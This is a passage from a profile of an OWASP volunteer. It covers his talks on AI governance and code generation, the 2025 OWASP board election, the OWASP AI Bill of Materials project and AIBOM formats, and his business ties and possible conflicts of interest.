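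Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort incoming claims by urgency. The committee might include the head of claims, a lawyer and someone from security. The lawyer would ask whether the model treats some customers unfairly, and the team would try it on one type of claim first. Monitoring matters because claims change, and an unchanged model trained on ordinary years may sort them badly after a flood.

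The order is sensible, and the committee resembles the mix of legal, risk and technology staff that Salhotra wanted to back the scanning rules at Nomura. But most of the advice would suit any large technology project, and the abstract does not identify who can stop one. A committee that can only advise will struggle to stop a project once a department has promised results.

The other talk, *Code Generation - Advantages, Risks and Mitigation Controls*, is about AI that writes software. Salhotra is enthusiastic about its speed and the people who could build programs for the first time. He then discusses licensing, how to choose projects suitable for generated code, and checks on privacy, security and legal limits while the tools are in use.

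His earlier work is most relevant to licensing. A model trained on public code can reproduce parts of it, and the original licence may require anyone who reuses those parts to publish their own source code. Linksys had this problem with its routers, but it is harder to notice in generated code than in code copied by hand, because the developer may not know where the code came from. A scanner that reads only the manifest would also miss it, because the copied lines are in the company's own files rather than in a listed library. A company therefore needs either a tool that compares its code with known open-source code or a rule that keeps generated code out of its most valuable products.

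### The 2025 board election

In the autumn of 2025 Salhotra stood for OWASP's Global Board. According to OWASP's *Global Board*, the board has seven members, elected for two years, who set the foundation's strategy, policies and annual budget. Four seats were open, and candidates had to have been paying members continuously since September 2024. Dirk (2025), a volunteer replying to the election announcement on a mailing list for OWASP leaders, complained that it did not explain what board members do.

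Candidates replied in writing to a set of questions, which *Gustavo Arreaza* reproduces with Arreaza's answers. Candidates had to describe their open-source contributions and leadership, and those with few had to name three results they would deliver in their first 90 days. Other questions were about a plan to raise OWASP's impact worldwide, a timetable for dealing with projects whose leaders had stopped responding, and support for Arab countries. Arreaza's answers total only a few hundred words. He promised to give inactive leaders 90 days to respond before he replaced them or archived the project.

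Adam Shostack, a threat modelling specialist, read the candidates' statements and published a line or two on each of the 14 candidates. He had said beforehand that he was looking for strategy and for clear, direct writing, which he expects of a board member. In *OWASP Board Thoughts 2025* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2025), he wrote that he "can't find answers" in Salhotra's "5233 words with pretty graphics" about what the candidate would do.

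Shostack's remark is good evidence that the statement was long and hard to use, since he gave up looking for the answers, but it is weaker evidence that the answers were missing. He was reading quickly, and in the same post he apologises to another candidate for mistaking a line on the page for the end of their statement. The first question also called for 90-day results only from people with few contributions, so Salhotra could reasonably have answered it with his record. He could not have answered the questions about impact and inactive projects that way, because both called for a plan.

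In an interview with Kosutic from about the time nominations opened, Salhotra described some of what he wanted for OWASP, though the interview was not a campaign statement. He spoke of bringing the organisation "to the next level" through conferences and contact with companies that use its work. He also wanted closer ties with other standards bodies and more contributors from outside Europe and the United States. These were aims more than plans, and most extended what he was already doing for the AI Exchange.

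He did not win a seat. The members elected Kelly Santalucia, Steve Springett, Marisa Fagan and Sam Stepanyan. OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026), the minutes of a board meeting, lists all four as directors. The winners were well known inside the organisation. Stepanyan was already on the board, and Santalucia had worked for OWASP for years.

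## The AI bill of materials project and his present roles, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, shortly before the board election, Salhotra began leading the OWASP AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM) Project. The project was new, unlike the three OWASP projects he joined in 2024, which other people had started. It suited his experience at Nomura, where he had worked on open-source libraries and was by then handling cyber risk from suppliers.

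### From software to AI models

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. A company can scan the programs it writes, but it often can't look inside one it has bought, so the supplier provides the list. When a flaw in a library becomes public, the customer searches its SBOMs for that library and finds the affected products without writing to every supplier.

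Most SBOMs use either CycloneDX, an OWASP project that Ecma International has adopted as a standard, or SPDX, which comes from the Linux Foundation. Both formats can now describe AI. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5, and Rajbahadur (2025) presents an extension of SPDX with 36 new fields for models, datasets and their origins.

An AIBOM builds on an SBOM because an AI system is also software. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) write in the policy memo *Driving AI Transparency* that any AIBOM must include or accompany a full SBOM of the system. The AIBOM then adds the models and the data. Allan Friedman previously worked on SBOMs at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

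Suppose a shop takes Qwen-7B, an open model from Alibaba Cloud, and trains it further on old customer emails to answer questions. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* uses Qwen-7B as an example, though the shop and its emails are invented here. The shop's record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen-7B, made by Alibaba Cloud and downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a code for the exact version |
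| Training data | Base model: web texts, books, code "etc."; further training: the shop's emails, marked as personal data |
| Licence | Alibaba Cloud's own licence, which allows commercial use on conditions |
| Dependencies | Hugging Face's Transformers library and the Python files that come with the model |
| Known risks | Invented answers; customers' details from the emails may appear in replies |

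If researchers later find a problem in Qwen-7B, the shop can see that its chatbot inherits it. The Python files belong on the list because the shop's computers run them when loading the model, and they can contain ordinary software flaws or malicious code. If another company builds on the shop's model, that company's record can name the shop's model as an ancestor, so readers can trace the new model back to Qwen-7B. In an example in the CycloneDX guide, the record for a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that the company Unsloth adapted names the original as its ancestor.

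The training data entry is the weak one, because the shop knows what was in its own emails but can only repeat Alibaba's description of the base model's data, which ends in "etc." Friedman and Leiserson expect this to be common, because many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. The fields most relevant to security will therefore often be empty for the most widely used models. In other cases the developer doesn't know what to enter, for instance because someone else cleaned and filtered the dataset before passing it on.

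Friedman and Leiserson would keep such fields in the record and have developers mark the gap as a "known unknown". A customer can then ask about it or choose another model, and won't mistake an empty field for a clean result. But the customer still doesn't know what the data contained. Even a record marked "complete" can have this gap. The CycloneDX guide marks Qwen-7B's record "complete" because it lists every file in the model's repository, but that list has no information about the texts that Alibaba trained the model on.

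An AIBOM may also contain false entries. A customer can check a file against its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but has no comparable way to check a developer's statement about training data. An AIBOM also describes a system at one point in time, while an AI agent that reads web pages and calls other companies' tools may depend on something new each time it runs. For this reason, Friedman and Leiserson warn against expecting an AIBOM to reveal every security problem.

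### The roadmap and its results

OWASP's page for the AIBOM Project promises a framework for documenting where models come from, what data and components went into them, and what risks they have. It also aims to help organisations adopt AI securely and to bring practitioners, researchers, regulators and vendors together. The work has five phases:

| Phase | Planned work | Target dates |
|---|---|---|
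| 1 | Guide to using AIBOMs in practice | Review November 2025, publication February 2026 |
| 2 | Review and standardisation of the format | Review November 2025, publication February 2026 |
| 3 | Open-source tools, ways to validate records, integration guides | Review August to December 2025, publication March 2026 |
| 4 | Partnerships and funding | Talks November 2025, fundraising December 2025 |
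| 5 | Promotion at conferences and elsewhere | Conference applications January 2026 |

CycloneDX was to define the format and its fields, and the AI Exchange was to help organisations adopt AIBOMs. Salhotra's project would review the format for security, safety and trust, and explain to readers, from regulators to developers, how to use it.

The guide was needed because the industry hasn't agreed on which of the many fields in CycloneDX and SPDX every company should fill in. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of 48 "minimum elements" in 2026 but said they were not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson therefore doubt that the list can serve as a minimum. A company making its first AI bill of materials has to decide for itself which facts are worth collecting, and its customers have to decide which to ask for.

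The schedule was ambitious for a new group of volunteers. In November 2025, when the first reviews were due, the project's page still listed forming a core team as a current task and still contained OWASP's template text for the leader, "put whatever you like here". That month Salhotra also left Nomura, founded a start-up and joined the advisory board of a security company.

The project does not seem to have published the guide, the format review or the tools under its name by December 2026. Stackforce's copy of Salhotra's profile from May 2026 still lists them as work in progress, with the February and March dates unchanged, and mentions no publication. A month later, Friedman and Leiserson cited the project as an example of a group "exploring approaches" to AIBOMs. Drafts may be circulating in the project's Slack channel, but only OWASP members can access it, and the roadmap promised public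 guidance.

A different part of OWASP published the CycloneDX guide on March 3, 2026. It explains field by field how to describe a model, which is close to what the second phase called for. OWASP CycloneDX credits its own AI/ML Working Group with the text. People from Salhotra's project may have contributed, since the two groups had planned to work together, but the guide is not evidence that his project met its deadline.

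The format still needs the kind of review that the AIBOM Project planned. According to the guide, CycloneDX based its fields for describing a model largely on an early toolkit from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Model designs and disclosure rules have changed a lot since then, and the CycloneDX community plans significant improvements in future versions.

### The AIBOM Generator

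OWASP also has a working AIBOM tool from other people, the AIBOM Generator. Helen Oakley and Dmitry Raidman introduced it at the RSA Conference in spring 2025 and gave it to OWASP's GenAI Security Project that December. SC Media's *AIBOM generator finds new home at OWASP to boost AI transparency*, an article produced in partnership with the GenAI project, calls it the first open-source tool to produce AIBOMs automatically for models on Hugging Face.

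The Generator extracts the available facts about a model, writes them out as a CycloneDX record and scores how complete the record is. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) describes this as a way to see where a model came from and how trustworthy its documentation is. The score makes gaps visible, but the tool cannot fill in facts that the developer never published, and a model with false documentation can still score highly.

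Oakley and Raidman were already leading a group on the subject with Daniel Bardenstein, within the SBOM community around CISA. The group had met every two weeks since September 2024 and written a document on what organisations could use AIBOMs for. Its minutes, in *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*, record that on August 18, 2025 someone proposed moving the next stage, choosing the minimum fields for an AIBOM, to OWASP's GenAI Security Project. Those present generally agreed.

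Salhotra became lead of the separate AIBOM Project in the same month. His career profile includes experience with "CISA SBOM initiatives", but his name is not in the team's attendance lists from March to September 2025. His absence is weak evidence that he took no part, because people added their own names to the lists and CISA's SBOM work had other groups.

Friedman and Leiserson call the AIBOM Project and the GenAI project's initiative "two distinct community-led efforts". Friedman attended many of the Tiger Team's meetings, so he was in a good position to tell the two efforts apart. They overlap, since each planned both tools and a guide to using AIBOMs. The Generator was already running when Salhotra's project promised tools for March 2026, so there was less need for another generator, but still some need for ways to validate the records.

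The GenAI project's guide also appears to be late. The December 2025 announcement said that a handbook was in preparation, but in July 2026 the initiative's page, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP AIBOM Generator Initiative*, listed only the tool and that announcement as new. The January issue of the *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Newsletter* named Raidman and Oakley as the initiative's leaders, but the May version of the initiative's page, *AIBOM Generator Initiative*, named Sonu Kumar and Jason Ross. A Sonu Kumar is also listed as a contributor to the AI Exchange, which Salhotra helps lead, so the two projects may now share a volunteer.

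### Posts in late 2026

On November 29, 2026, the OWASP AI Exchange still listed Salhotra as co-lead and gave his company as Zenjin AI. The entry does not give his title at the company or explain what it does, and neither his SC Media biography nor his career profile mentions it. The career profile does list him as founder of an unnamed start-up from November 2025, described as "Creating the Obvious—Before It's Obvious". Zenjin AI could be that start-up or a later job, but no source connects the two.

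He also still runs SNM Consulting, and since November 2024 he has co-chaired the governing board of the Global CISO Leadership Foundation, which runs a certification programme for security chiefs. By his account on Stackforce, he acts as chair, oversees the curriculum and committees, and promotes the certificate to the industry. His SC Media biography lists "GCISO", the foundation's abbreviation, among his credentials, so he appears to hold the certificate himself. MSSP Alert's *Chirag Arora* lists Arora as chair of the foundation's separate advisory board, but does not confirm what Salhotra does there.

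According to his biography, he also has a leadership role in OWASP's work on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for products that contain software. Some requirements apply from September 11, 2026 and all of them from December 11, 2027, according to OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security group. They apply to anyone who sells such a product in the EU, wherever the seller is based. The Act requires an SBOM covering at least the product's main components, which gives companies a legal reason to produce the records that CycloneDX was designed for.

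In *Eclipse Foundation and OWASP Join Forces to Strengthen Open Source Security*, Nwadishi (2026) announced on July 30, 2026 that the two foundations had agreed to help the industry prepare for the Act. OWASP was to contribute its security projects, standards and teaching material, and Eclipse its experience with open-source governance and regulation. Salhotra's part in the CRA work is unclear. His biography lists "CRA" among his roles without explanation, and his career profile mentions it briefly in an entry about a company he advises.

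### Investments and OWASP's rules

That company is RiskProfiler, which sells risk assessment and threat intelligence. Salhotra is both an investor in it and a member of its advisory board. His career profile lists these current ties to security companies and venture funds:

| Since | Company or fund | Role |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Virsec Systems, security software | Advisory board member |
| May 2023 | Pocket Security, security education for non-profits | Strategic adviser |
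| August 2023 | Preface Ventures, venture capital | Limited partner |
| October 2023 | Emergent Ventures, venture capital | Limited partner |
| November 2025 | RiskProfiler, risk assessment and threat intelligence | Investor and advisory board member |
| January 2026 | AI Security Academy | Strategic adviser |

He joined Virsec's advisory board two months after he became global head of application security at Nomura. He co-founded a venture called Suraksha Catalyst in June 2024 and left it in September 2025. According to his biography for OWASP Global AppSec EU, the Vienna conference, he is a limited partner in "several" venture firms, while the profile lists two. Limited partners put money into funds whose managers choose the investments, so Salhotra may also have small indirect stakes in companies he did not pick.

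Under OWASP's conflict-of-interest policy, directors, principal officers, employees and members of committees that have powers from the board owe a duty of loyalty, which means they must put OWASP's interests above their own when they make decisions for it. Leading a project does not by itself put a volunteer in any of those groups. The code of conduct also covers ordinary members, and project leaders have to be members. It tells people to avoid self-dealing and any relationship that impairs OWASP's independence or appears to.

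Under OWASP's legal policies, leaders and contributors should also avoid accepting "gifts, payments, or influence from vendors". This probably refers to payments meant to sway OWASP's work, since many of its volunteers work for security vendors, but read literally it would rule out a paid seat on any security vendor's advisory board. It is unclear from Salhotra's profile whether his seats are paid, and there is no evidence that he has used an OWASP project to favour a company.

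RiskProfiler is the clearest example of the risk. He writes in his profile that he draws on his OWASP leadership, including the AIBOM Project, to advise the company on its products and market position. Sharing general knowledge of the field is legitimate, but it would be a conflict of interest if an OWASP guide recommended the company's products, or if he gave the company early access to a draft that its competitors could not see. The AI Exchange's ban on promotion also covers companies and individuals, so it addresses product recommendations but not early access to drafts.

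Salhotra handles sponsorship for both the AIBOM Project and the AI Exchange, so he asks for money in the industry he invests in. He lists his business interests in his career profile, but his biographies mention only unnamed companies and funds. The AI Exchange's contributor page lists only Zenjin AI as his affiliation, so a reader of the guide would have to look elsewhere to learn of his stake in RiskProfiler.
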